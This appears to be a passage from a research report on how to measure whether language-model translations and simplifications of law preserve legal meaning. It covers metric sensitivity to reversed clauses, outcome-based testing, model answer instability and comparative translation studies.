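Pairs of raters gave the same score for legal meaning only 26% of the time, compared with 57% for whether the text had become simpler and 60% for the type of clause. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.10.

That figure slightly understates how much the raters agreed, because the measure treats a 9 and a 10 as no closer than a 1 and a 10. Baral recalculated agreement with a version designed for ordered scales and got 0.325, which is still low. For 63% of the passages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least six points apart.

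The disagreement was systematic, with three of the students giving an average of 7.61 and the other two 4.34. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that the raters' expertise let them infer context or case law that the model did not have, and that the disagreement reflects how hard the task is. That may be part of the explanation, but such a consistent gap also suggests that one group scored more strictly than the other.

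Beauchemin and colleagues used the average of the five ratings as the final score. With the group averages above, the overall score is about 6.3, which falls between the "imprecise" and "accurate" brackets and is not close to either group's average. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), a study of simplified Vietnamese law, at least two law students rated each text and settled large differences by discussion. The raters can defend the resulting score, although one of them may simply have given in. That study also combined several criteria into a single accuracy score, with 40% for preserving content and 20% for clarity, so clarity could offset some lost legal content.

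### JUDGEBERT and its two sanity checks

Beauchemin and colleagues used the FrJUDGE ratings to train JUDGEBERT, a small French language model that takes in an original and its simplification and predicts the students' average score. On passages not used in training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings, compared with 0.46 for BERTScore. (A correlation, written *r*, is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.)

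The comparison favours JUDGEBERT, because most of the other metrics, including this version of BERTScore, used models trained on English. JUDGEBERT was also the only metric trained on these ratings.

The researchers added two sanity checks that need no human ratings. A metric should give a sentence paired with itself at least 99% of the maximum score, and two unrelated sentences no more than 1%. They made the second check harder by pairing sentences from two Quebec laws with similar vocabulary, the Automobile Insurance Act and the Highway Safety Code.

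The original JUDGEBERT failed both checks on every pair. The researchers then trained a second version, JUDGEBERT-DA, with 594 extra examples of identical and unrelated sentences. This version passed both checks on every new pair, and no other metric did. BERTScore, for instance, always passed the check on identical sentences but never scored unrelated ones low enough.

JUDGEBERT-DA also reached a correlation of 0.97, but this is much less impressive because the test set included identical and unrelated pairs, which are easy to tell apart. Unmodified BERTScore's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.94 on the same set.

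The checks on identical and unrelated sentences are reasonable minimum requirements, but a metric could pass both without responding to legal meaning. Identical sentences share all their words and unrelated ones share few, so a program that measured only word overlap could pass after some adjustment to its scale. To find out whether a metric responds to legal meaning or to wording, evaluators have to change one while keeping the other fixed.

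### LexFlip: small edits that reverse the law

Baral did this in LexFlip, published in September 2026. It contains 373 sentences from the same two Quebec statutes, each with one small edit, such as *peut* (may) for *doit* (must), *l'assureur* (the insurer) for *l'assuré* (the insured), or an amount multiplied by ten. Of these edits, 310 belong to the six families that Baral considers unambiguous changes to the law. The edited sentences have an average token Jaccard similarity of 0.93 with their originals. Baral also filtered out edits that made a sentence ungrammatical, so that a metric could not succeed just by detecting the errors.

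Each metric scored every original sentence against itself, against its edited version and against an unrelated sentence from the same statutes. Baral then calculated a margin:

> margin = (identical score − edited score) / (identical score − unrelated score)

The margin is how much a metric's score changes when an edit changes the law, divided by the metric's working range. It is 1 if the edited sentence gets the same score as an unrelated one, and 0 if the edit doesn't affect the score. Dividing by the working range makes the comparison fair to metrics such as BERTScore that use only part of their scale.

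The model judge, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, graded each pair five times using Baral's reconstruction of the FrJUDGE rubric. Its average scores were 10.00 for identical sentences, 6.69 for edited ones and 1.06 for unrelated ones. Its margin was therefore (10.00 − 6.69) / (10.00 − 1.06) = 3.31 / 8.94 = 0.370. The table shows selected results, with the scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Metric | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
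|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, lower score | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| Entailment, omissions only | 0.784 | 0.432 | 0.042 | 0.473 |
| Entailment, additions only | 0.784 | 0.469 | 0.043 | 0.424 |
| Model judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Token Jaccard | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| LaBSE, a sentence embedding | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore with a French model | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
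| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 |

The seven embedding metrics, including three versions of BERTScore, had margins between 0.022 and 0.039. They were less sensitive to the edits than plain word counting, probably because "must" and "may" are different words with similar embeddings. All seven always ranked the identical sentence above the edited one, but a margin of 0.02 is of no practical use when an accurate paraphrase could easily lower the score by more.

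Two-way entailment did best, as the "must" and "may" example suggests, but it would have failed the check on identical sentences. When a sentence was paired with itself, the program's average score was 0.78, and it reached 99% for only 1.3% of these pairs. A metric that scores identical sentences this low will raise many false alarms. Even so, Baral recommends that researchers report this check without using it to exclude metrics, since here it would have excluded the one most sensitive to changes in legal meaning.

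#### Some reversals are harder to detect than others

As a group, the metrics did not detect any type of edit easily. Averaged over all 13 scorers, the margin was 0.333 for a deleted "not", 0.256 for an amount multiplied by ten and 0.241 for "must" changed to "may". It was only 0.035 for swapping the insurer and the insured, which is a serious error to miss because it changes who has to pay. These averages include the embedding metrics, which barely responded to any edit, and there were only 14 party swaps.

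The model judge gave much lower scores when a duty became an option, averaging 4.72 for changes from *doit* ("must") to *peut* ("may") and 8.02 for the reverse. Baral concludes that the judge was grading how serious a change was, not whether the texts were equivalent. The scores aren't a reliable measure of seriousness either. If a policy says that the insurer "may" refuse a late claim and the restatement says that it "must", a customer with a good excuse might not bother to claim.

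#### The rubric's share of the blame

The judge's generous scores came largely from its instructions. The rubric deducts one point per error, so a text with a reversed clause can lose only one point for it. The same model's margin rose from 0.421 with the rubric to 0.687 with a bare instruction that did not list the four error types. Repeating the test with the same prompt changed the margin by only 0.002.

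With the simpler prompt, the judge was about as sensitive as two-way entailment. A rubric for law would work better if one fatal error decided the score, rather than the number of errors. This presumably applies to human raters too, since the students used the same system of deductions.

The judge results come from one model, and other models may do better or worse. JUDGEBERT was not among the 13 scorers, so its sensitivity to such edits is unknown.

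### Why a word count predicted the ratings

Baral also compared the metrics with the FrJUDGE ratings. The simplest measure, the difference in length between the original and the simplification, had a correlation of 0.641 with the students' average scores. The best embedding metric reached 0.482 and two-way entailment 0.395. Only the model judge had a higher correlation than length, at 0.755.

This happened because the students deducted a point for each error, and the most common error was an omission, which usually makes a text shorter. A large drop in length therefore tended to go with a low rating. But length doesn't show which words are missing, and it hardly changes when a writer replaces one word with another. *Doit* and *peut*, for example, have the same number of letters. Length had the lowest margin of anything Baral tested.

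A developer who chose a metric only by its correlation with these ratings would therefore prefer counting words to testing entailment, which shows that matching the ratings is not enough. Across the 13 scorers, the rank correlation between agreement with the ratings and sensitivity to reversals was 0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.75. That interval is too wide to tell whether the relationship is generally positive or negative.

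#### What the human ceiling implies

To find out how well a person would do at the same task, Baral correlated each student's scores with the average of the other four and used the mean correlation, 0.597, as the human ceiling. A metric with a correlation of about 0.6 therefore agrees with the panel about as well as a typical law student does.

JUDGEBERT and the model judge both exceeded this ceiling, but not because they were better at insurance law than the students. The average of five ratings is easier to predict than any one student's score because it smooths out differences in strictness. Baral puts the reliability of the average at 0.811, so a metric could in theory reach a correlation of 0.90, the square root of that number. The comparison is also approximate, because Baral calculated the ceiling from all 297 passages and the metrics' results from test sets of 89.

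The low ceiling is also a reason for caution about human review. If a publisher asks one law student to check a leaflet, the verdict may depend as much on the student as on the leaflet. And if the ratings are this inconsistent, a metric that matches them perfectly only reproduces the average opinion of raters who disagree with each other.

### Would a harmless paraphrase lower the score too?

LexFlip's limits affect even its clearest results. Baral labelled the edits by definition, without asking lawyers whether each one changed the law. This is reasonable for most swaps of "must" and "may", but context can matter. In *Khosa*, Canada's Supreme Court had to decide whether a provision gave judges a choice when the English and French wording suggested different answers. Baral also made the edits from templates, one per sentence, so a developer could train a metric to spot these swaps without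 making it better at detecting other changes.

LexFlip also lacks harmless paraphrases for comparison, which is a more serious gap. A program that reacted strongly to every change of wording would have a high margin on LexFlip but be useless in practice, because every restatement changes the wording.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how misleading a test without this control can be. They changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and a language model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased a sentence in each question, the model changed its answer in 14.1%, so most of the apparent gender bias may have been sensitivity to any change at all. Baral cites this work and says that the next version of LexFlip should include such a control.

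In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) prepared four variants of each of 20 short software and clinical instructions. Two variants kept the instruction's meaning and two reversed it. In each pair, one variant was worded similarly to the original and the other was worded differently. Frias could therefore compare faithful and reversed variants that shared the same number of words with the original.

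Nine embedding setups scored the variants on two tasks, making 18 tests. People tend to write reversals as light edits and faithful versions as free rewordings. When Frias compared variants written this way, every reversal outscored every faithful version in 13 of the 18 tests. When the amount of shared wording was held equal, the better setups could tell the two apart. In the most direct comparison, the two strongest setups ranked a faithful paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Embeddings therefore contain some information about reversals, but differences in wording usually affect the scores much more.

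Frias tested working software that used cosine similarity to check whether rewritten instructions kept their meaning. It approved all 56 edits that changed the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug". That pair scored 0.96, and the software flagged only scores below 0.60. Changing "must" to "should" was among the edits it handled worst.

Frias also tried an entailment program, which told faithful and altered texts apart fairly well on one set (0.83, where 0.5 is chance) but hardly at all on a second, separately written set (0.53). This weakens the case for entailment, though Frias's sets are small, one person supplied all the labels, and none of the texts are statutes. Baral also warns that edits such as a deleted "not" resemble the examples used to train entailment programs, so the margin of 0.670 might reflect familiarity with that kind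 of sentence. It remains unclear how well entailment would work on ordinary restatements of law.

### Ranking clauses for review

Baral recommends using such scores to decide which clauses a person should check first. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 simplified clauses and a lawyer with time to read 200. The lawyer should find more errors by reading the 200 with the lowest two-way entailment scores than by reading 200 at random, provided the metric works on that kind of text. False alarms take up some of the lawyer's time but do not harm customers.

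The other 800 clauses would still be unchecked. Even on LexFlip's simple edits, two-way entailment failed to rank the original sentence above the edited one in 6.7% of cases, and the model judge failed in 13.7%. Some of those cases may involve swaps of "and" and "or" that don't change the law. But the judge gave clauses in which an option had become a duty an average score of 8.02, so a publisher who approved everything scored 7 or higher, the "accurate" bracket in FrJUDGE, would have let many of them through.

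Changing the cutoff does not solve the problem. With the embedding setups, Frias tried five cutoffs taken from existing software and guidance. Averaged over faithful and reversed texts, the best result was 70% correct and the median was 52.5%. A cutoff strict enough to catch a one-word reversal also rejects faithful versions that use plainer words, which are what a plain-language project wants to publish.

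Before relying on a metric even for triage, a publisher can test it on pairs of texts where it is known whether the legal meaning matches. Frias recommends including pairs that share almost all their wording but reach opposite decisions, and pairs that reach the same decision in different words. Someone other than the developer should write some of the pairs, since one of Frias's attempted repairs scored 75% on the first set of texts but 53% on the separately written one.

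A reviewer can find some errors without a sophisticated metric. A short program can list every number, date and party in both texts, and comparing the lists would expose a tenfold error in an amount. A lost exception or a changed condition is harder to find this way, so the reviewer may have to apply both texts to a few cases to see whether the outcomes differ.

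## Can a restatement be tested by the decisions it leads to?

In an outcome-based test, a tester applies the authoritative text and the restatement to the same facts and counts the cases in which the outcomes differ. The committee that restyled the American evidence rules relied on the same idea. A restatement that shared no words with the authoritative text would pass if every case came out the same under both.

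### Counting the cases that come out differently

The plain *disagreement rate* is the share of test cases with different outcomes:

> disagreement rate = cases that differ / all cases

This counts a stolen bicycle the same as an emptied house, and an everyday situation the same as a very rare one. A weighted rate takes both into account:

> weighted rate = sum of (frequency × cost) over the cases that differ / sum of (frequency × cost) over all cases

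The invented theft policy used earlier requires written notice within 30 days of discovering the theft, and serious illness excuses a delay. The leaflet counts the 30 days from the theft and omits the excuse. In each case below, the question is whether the insurer may refuse the claim because of the notice. The frequencies and values are also invented, and the days in each case are counted from the theft.

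| Situation | Claims per 1,000 | Value of each | Refusal allowed under policy? | Refusal allowed under leaflet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices at once, writes within a week | 900 | $1,000 | No | No |
| Notices at once, writes on day 45 without excuse | 40 | $1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Notices at once, phones but never writes | 30 | $1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Long trip: discovers a burglary on day 40, writes on day 50 | 20 | $10,000 | No | Yes |
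| Notices at once, falls seriously ill, writes on day 46 | 5 | $1,000 | No | Yes |
| Weekend away: discovers on day 2, writes on day 31 | 5 | $1,000 | No | Yes |

Three of the six situations differ, so the unweighted rate is 50%. Weighting by frequency alone gives 30 claims in 1,000, or 3%. Weighting by value as well gives $210,000 out of $1,180,000, or about 18%, which is higher mainly because people on long trips lose more to burglars.

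All three figures are correct. A publisher can use the 3% to judge how many claimants the leaflet could mislead, and the 18% to judge how much money is at stake. The 50% mostly reflects how hard the tester looked for cases where the leaflet would mislead.

### Asking people who have read only one version

One way to find the outcomes is to give one group the original and another the restatement, then ask both the same questions. Each person reads only one text, because someone who has seen the illness exception in the policy will remember it when reading the leaflet. Lawyers' answers can show what each text supports, and lay readers' answers show what the public would take from it.

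*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a large study of this kind at Google. The researchers had Gemini, Google's language model, simplify 31 short texts from six fields, including law. They then randomly assigned 4,563 people without a background in the field to read the original, the simplified version or both. Each text came with two multiple-choice questions, which the researchers wrote without seeing the simplified versions.

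People who could consult the original while answering got 44.3% of the questions right, and those who could consult the simplified version got 48.2%. For legal texts, the gain was 3.5 percentage points. Readers of the simplified versions were more confident, although they still got more than half of the answers wrong.

An average gain like this can hide meaning drift. If a leaflet helps a hundred readers find the deadline and misleads five who needed the exception, the average score goes up. A test for drift would need a question about each condition and exception, to check whether the restatement's readers do worse than the original's readers on any of them.

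Text length is another difficulty. In pilot studies, Guidroz and colleagues found that long texts could test how well people search rather than how well they understand, so they used shorter ones. But an exception in a real policy may be many pages away from the rule it limits.

### Asking a model to answer from each version

A language model can answer the questions instead, which is much cheaper. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes such a test for English speakers who need to check a translation they can't read. A model lists the facts in the English source and writes questions about them. It answers the questions first from the source and then from the translation, which has been machine-translated back into English. Different answers suggest an error.

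Ki and colleagues tried this on COVID-19 information to which they had added eight kinds of error. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets of answers overlapped by an average of 0.82 when the translation contained spelling mistakes and 0.50 when a phrase had changed its meaning.

In the theft example, the answer to "When do the 30 days start?" would be "on discovery" according to the policy and "on the day of the theft" according to the leaflet. This mismatch is more useful to an editor than a similarity score. But Ki and colleagues compared answers using shared words and embeddings, so an answer with "may" could still score close to one with "must". Yes-or-no questions about specific facts avoid this problem. Some questions should also come from the restatement, since questions written only from the source could miss a condition that the restatement added.

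### Turning the text into code

A third way is to write each text as a program and run both programs on the same facts. Programs can process thousands of cases and always give the same answer for the same facts. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites an early success in which a program for calculating family benefits matched the official simulator and revealed that another program, OpenFisca, was missing a rule.

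The program was written in Catala, a language designed for tax law that lets programmers write a general rule and its exceptions much as a statute does. Lawyers and programmers usually write Catala together, and they can spend hours on a single section of law. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, tested whether language models could help. They collected 591 French provisions on subjects such as housing benefits, inheritance and income tax, each with its published Catala code, and set 89 aside for testing. The models received the text of a provision and the definitions of the data it used, and had to write the code.

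OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced grammatically valid code for only 2.2% of the test provisions when given no examples, but for 88.8% when given 16. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the best of the smaller models the researchers trained on the other provisions, reached 93.3%.

Valid code can still get the law wrong, and the benchmark's other four metrics measured only how closely the code resembled the published version. On CodeBLEU, which combines shared words with the structure of the code, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 61.2 out of 100 and GPT-4.1 scored 52.2. These metrics have the same weakness as those for ordinary text. One output lost points for ending a period "on or before 30 April" instead of "before 1 May", which means the same. Another output left out an exception. Lorenzo and colleagues had few test cases with known answers and left testing the outcomes to future work.

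Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, tested whether decision rules written by a language model give the same outcomes as official ones. The Dutch government has a website where people can check whether they need a permit for activities that affect the environment. Graus had GPT-5.1 write new versions of the website's decision rules from the legal text and a list of the inputs and outputs to use. On 13,080 combinations of facts, the new rules agreed with the government's own 51% to 53% of the time, averaged over 58 sets of rules. GPT-5.1 ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, which may have lowered agreement.

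Generated rules that were structurally similar to the official ones did not always lead to the same outcomes. The generated rules on wind turbine noise had a structural similarity of 0.85 to the official ones but reached the same outcome in only 30% of cases. The rules on alarm systems had a similarity of 0.37 but reached the same outcome in every case, because the model had removed steps that had no effect.

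Newer models do much better on tax forms. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had models turn American tax forms and their instructions into programs, check them against worked examples and rewrite any line of the form that came out wrong. With GPT-6, the finished program got every line right on a separate set of tax returns prepared by accountants. Without writing a program, GPT-6 got 38% of the returns completely right, or 66% with web search. But tax forms are an easy case because they already spell out the calculation and need less interpretation than a statute.

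Han and colleagues also went beyond test cases. They took 50 lines that Claude Opus 5.5 had coded and used another AI tool to compare each with a reference program. The tool had to prove that the two would always give the same result, or find facts for which they would not. It proved 43 equivalent and found counterexamples for the other seven. Six of these came from mistakes by Opus, and the seventh came from an error in the reference program, which gave certain widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

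A proof like this covers every possible case, and a counterexample gives a reviewer the exact facts to check. But these studies compared programs with each other. To compare a policy with a leaflet, someone has to code both, and a difference between the programs might come from the coding rather than the leaflet. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard in which the person coding the law also decides each test scenario personally. If the program reaches a different decision, the coder rechecks the scenario and the rules.

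### Choosing the cases

The choice of cases can determine the result. The leaflet would have a disagreement rate of 0% if a tester tried only the prompt letter, the late letter and the phone call, but 100% if the tester tried only the long trip, the illness and the weekend away.

Random sampling is fairer but can miss rare problems. If 3% of claims come out differently, a random sample of 20 has a 54% chance (0.97^20) of containing none of them. With 100 claims, the chance falls to about 5%. Even the perfect score on American tax returns did not test the whole program, since the returns used only about 73% of its branches, the alternative paths it can follow depending on the facts.

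The best remedy is to test cases at the boundaries. For every number, date and condition in either text, the tester writes one case just inside it and one just outside. For the theft clause, the tester would include letters on day 30 and day 31, counted first from the theft and then from its discovery, as well as late letters from customers who were ill and from customers who were not. The tester has to draw the boundaries from both texts, because someone working only from the leaflet would not think to ask about illness.

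Software can do this systematically once the law is in code. When the facts were all yes-or-no questions, Graus tried every combination of up to ten of them, for at most 1,024 cases. *CUTECat* (2024) introduced a tool that runs a Catala program on one set of facts, records the conditions the program checks, and works out which facts would make it take a different branch. On programs for French and American laws, the tool generated hundreds of thousands of distinct cases in less than seven hours of computing time.

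Boundary cases are good for finding drift, but they exaggerate how often it matters because few real customers write on day 31. An insurer would need its claims records to estimate how often such cases occur.

### When the original has no clear outcome

Some cases have no agreed outcome even under the original text. If a customer with a broken wrist writes ten days late, two lawyers could read the same policy and disagree about whether "serious illness" prevented the customer from giving notice on time.

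People can reach different decisions from the same rule even when it looks exact. Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote a program to enforce speed limits, using data from a car on an hour-long commute. The programs issued different numbers of tickets. According to Robohub, the researchers attributed this to the assumptions the programmers had to make, such as whether to tolerate minor violations. If half of the programmers had worked from a paraphrase of the rule, observers could easily have blamed the paraphrase for the differences.

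A tester therefore needs to know how often people disagree when they all read the original. Suppose two lawyers who read the policy disagree on 10 of 100 cases, while a lawyer who reads the policy and one who reads the leaflet disagree on 14. The leaflet then probably accounts for about four of the 14. This baseline rate of disagreement could be high for difficult clauses, given how much the law students' ratings of Quebec insurance clauses varied.

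With more readers, the tester can compare how their answers split. If 55% of readers think the original covers a loss and 95% think the restatement does, the majority answer is the same, but the restatement has resolved an ambiguity. It helps to let readers answer "unclear" and to count a change from "unclear" to "yes" as drift.

Models may be worse than people at revealing such ambiguities. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same answers to a Thai bar exam. Where the grading rules left a question open, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but 22 of the 26 models gave grades in or near the range of the majority reading. Someone who had asked only the models might have concluded that the rules were clear. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes the related objection that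 judges who ask chatbots for the ordinary meaning of a disputed term assume there is one correct answer.

### When the model changes its answer

A model can also give different answers from the same text. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, summarized 500 American appeal cases in which the judges had disagreed, and asked models which side should win. They asked each question 20 times in identical words, with the models set to be as predictable as possible. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who reviewed some of the contradictory answers found no unsound reasoning; the answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument.

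These questions were designed to be hard, and the models are now old. Working out whether day 50 is more than 30 days after a theft should be much easier for current models.

Rewording the question can change the answer too. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 short scenarios about whether an insurance policy covered a loss, and asked about each in nine ways. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same answer all nine times. Some wordings would confuse people as well, such as asking whether the model disagreed that a customer was *not* covered. But even without the four most confusing wordings, models gave the same answer to the other five only 33% of the time.

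Apart from GPT-4, Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose models with little training beyond predicting text, so their results probably overstate the problem for current models. Newer evidence is mixed and mostly comes from outside law. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording still caused substantial inconsistency in 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), models from five families gave the same moral verdict on both versions of at least nine of ten reworded scenarios, but this was a very small test.

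Repeated runs can separate random variation from a real difference between texts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used such runs to measure how often models changed their verdicts on identical scenarios before testing altered ones. For the leaflet, a tester could ask the same question 20 times with each text. If the model allows the insurer to refuse in one run with the policy and 19 with the leaflet, the difference is almost certainly real. If the counts are nine and 12, it could easily be chance.

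A study of contracts, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), shows why repeating the same request matters. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed five to seven of its 90 judgments when the researchers varied the amount or order of the output they requested. But it also changed six to nine when they repeated the same request, so the variations may have had no effect.

The same study found that some answers were consistently wrong, and repeating the test can't reveal such errors. In every run, a model might excuse customers who fall ill because insurers often do, even though the leaflet doesn't mention illness. The test would then miss that the leaflet had lost the exception. To catch such errors, the tester needs answers from a source other than the model. *Grading Executable Legal Rules* uses independent records of real outcomes, and an insurer could similarly use past claims that its staff had decided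 from the policy itself.

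## How faithfully do language models translate and simplify law?

The main studies of how well models translate and simplify law have experts score the restatements or use a metric to compare them with an official version. They do not test outcomes. Many of the models are also out of date, so the scores are a weak guide to what current models can do. The kinds of mistakes the models made are probably a better guide, because they follow from how models produce text.

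### Why models drift

A language model generates likely wording, and the correct legal term is often not the most likely one. In South Tyrol, for example, an Italian province where German and Italian are both official languages, German-language legal texts belong to the Italian legal system, so they need different terms from those used in Germany or Austria. A state examination (*esame di stato* in Italian) is called a *Staatsexamen* in Germany but a *Staatsprüfung* in South Tyrol. A local commission standardizes such terms, and its decisions bind public authorities.

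*Let's Tackle This Translation Task* (Di Natale, Chiocchetti and Alber, 2026) tested how models translate Italian legal sentences into South Tyrolean German. It also examined the reasoning that two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Plus, wrote before translating. This reasoning often justified a term as more common or more formal, and it usually treated "legal German" as a single language. That can send a reader to the wrong law. The Italian civil code is called the *Zivilgesetzbuch* in South Tyrol, so a translation that used Germany's more familiar *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch* would name the German civil code.

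A model's written reasoning is only partial evidence of why it chose a word. The reasoning sometimes mentioned checking a dictionary or the Italian Civil Code, but Di Natale and colleagues found little sign that these sources influenced the result.

Models also sometimes choose one legal term without adjusting related terms to match. In South Tyrol, a *Mieter* is a tenant under a tenancy agreement, while a *Bestandnehmer* is a lessee under any lease. DeepSeek-R1 translated one party as *Bestandnehmer* but left the other as *Vermieter* (landlord) instead of *Bestandgeber* (lessor). The two parties therefore seemed to have signed different kinds of contract.

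Translation software can make this worse by splitting a document into sentences and sending them to the model separately. A model that receives only section 40 of a statute can't use the definition of "automobile" in section 1. Translations of even short passages can be inconsistent. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a law exam question about 200 acres of land. The Danish translation first gives the size as 200 acres and later as 200 hectares, which is about two and a half times as large.

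The lease example also shows that a translation can hide a model's uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did not establish from the context whether the person was a tenant or a lessee, so the model guessed that the rarer word was the South Tyrolean one. The translation contained only the chosen word.

Exceptions are most at risk when a model simplifies law, because a request for a simple explanation encourages it to leave out details. *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, the study of simplified Vietnamese law, had four models explain 60 articles twice each. Each model lost between 19 and 23 exceptions in its 120 explanations. These counts were similar even though the models differed widely in their other errors, so the task itself probably caused some of the omissions.

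### Do general models translate law better than specialized ones?

General models beat specialized ones in tests on Swiss and Hong Kong law. At the European Parliament, a smaller model with extra training on the institution's own translations did better than a general one. These results differ partly because the researchers measured different things.

*SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 180,000 pairs of matching passages from Swiss laws, Federal Supreme Court press releases, and headnotes, which summarize the court's leading decisions. The passages are in German, French and Italian, and some of the laws are also in Romansh or English. Legally trained members of the research team scored a sample of translations from 0 to 100 for completeness and accuracy, with two people independently scoring each translation against the official one.

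The table shows the average scores for four systems, all based on models from 2024 or earlier. The last column comes from GEMBA-MQM, a metric that uses GPT-4o to look for errors.

| System | Laws, experts | Headnotes, experts | Laws, GEMBA-MQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model | 94.6 | 89.2 | 88.9 |
| o1, a general model with reasoning | 89.9 | 84.3 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with extra training on Swiss legal texts | 85.7 | 84.9 | 81.8 |
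| MADLAD-400-7B, a translation system | 83.8 | 71.8 | 88.6 |

MADLAD-400 did much worse on headnotes than on laws. Headnotes are longer and leave more room for interpretation, which may also be why the experts agreed less about them. On laws, MADLAD-400 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same GEMBA-MQM scores, but the experts scored them 11 points apart.

Niklaus and colleagues then built a better model judge, SwiLTra-Judge, which averages grades from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its rank correlation with the experts' scores was 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the next best metric and less than 0.2 for BERTScore. But over the whole benchmark, it gave MADLAD-400 the highest score for laws, even though the experts had ranked that model last of the four. The top scores were close, so the judge may distinguish good translations from bad ones without reliably ranking the good ones.

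The judges agreed more closely with the experts when instructed to deduct points for errors, as the experts did. But Baral found that this kind of rubric made a judge less sensitive to reversed clauses. Both results can be right, because a judge can copy how experts score and still give too little weight to a single fatal error.

An average score can also hide how often translations change the law's meaning. One system could average 95 out of 100 because every translation lost five points for small flaws, and another because 95 of 100 translations were perfect and five were worthless. The second system would be far more dangerous to someone who relied on one of those five.

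#### Extra training on EU legislation

Lorini, Vlaic and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, tested translation from English into the other 23 official EU languages. They work for the European Parliament's translation service, which has a large store of past translations. They further trained EuroLLM-22B, an openly available model for European languages, on 20,000 passages of legislation per language, each about a sentence long. They compared the resulting model with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is much newer than the models in the Swiss study but no longer Anthropic's latest.

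| System | BLEU on legislation | COMET on legislation |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B without extra training | 49.7 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.9 | 91.3 |
| EuroLLM-22B trained on legislation | 62.0 | 92.2 |
| EuroLLM-22B trained on other Parliament texts, then on legislation | 63.2 | 92.3 |

The best version of EuroLLM-22B led Claude by nine points on BLEU, which counts shared words, but by only one on COMET, which predicts human ratings. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from reproducing the Parliament's usual wording. This is valuable in EU law, where the same concept should always have the same name.

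The comparison also favoured the trained model. Lorini and colleagues removed near-duplicates, but the training and test passages came from the same 112 documents. EuroLLM-22B had therefore been trained on the Parliament's translations of terms in those documents, while Claude received each passage without context, examples or a glossary. The result is still relevant to a translation service that often works on amendments to existing laws, but EuroLLM-22B's lead might be smaller for a law on a new subject. The researchers used only automatic metrics and recommended human evaluation as a next step.

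Irish and Maltese gained the most from the extra training, at 19.4 BLEU points each, compared with an average of 13.5. Irish rose from 43.9 to 63.3 and Maltese from 52.2 to 71.6, the second-highest score of any language. But Maltese came last on COMET and Irish second to last. Estonian came last on BLEU and first on COMET. Maltese translations that match the official wording so closely are unlikely to be the worst in meaning, so COMET is probably unreliable for Maltese, though only people who read the language could check this.

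#### A glossary and several checks

Training a model on legal texts doesn't guarantee better translations. In *TransLaw*, Xuan and Kit (2025) tested 13 models on translating English judgments of Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal. They collected 344 judgments with professional Chinese translations, which gave them 11,099 sentence pairs. GPT-4o, a general model, averaged 72.7 on two automatic metrics. ChatLaw-33B, a legal model, averaged 65.7, lower than Qwen-7B, a general model about a fifth its size. Xuan and Kit suspect that the legal models started from weaker general ones and that legal training did not make up the difference.

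They then divided the work among seven copies of the same model. One coordinated the process, another looked up terms in the Hong Kong Department of Justice's glossaries, and a third translated each sentence using the earlier sentences as context. The other four checked the meaning, terminology, citations and style. The translator revised each sentence until the checkers had no more suggestions or the process reached a set limit. According to a conference abstract for *TransLaw*, this took no more than three rounds.

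GPT-4o's average rose from 72.7 to 88.5 with this method. ChatLaw-13B, the weakest model, rose from 61.7 to 79.4, higher than GPT-4o's average without it. How a publisher sets up a translation can therefore matter more than which model it uses, although these averages don't separate the effect of the glossary from that of the checks.

Ten certified legal translators also scored 200 passages, all from one criminal appeal judgment. They rated the full system's GPT-4o translation as more accurate in legal meaning than the official human translation, but weaker in coherence and style. The researchers estimate that a human translation of the judgment would cost about $1,390, compared with $464 for the system's translation plus human editing. Nearly all of the $464 is for the editing.

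#### Hindi and smaller languages

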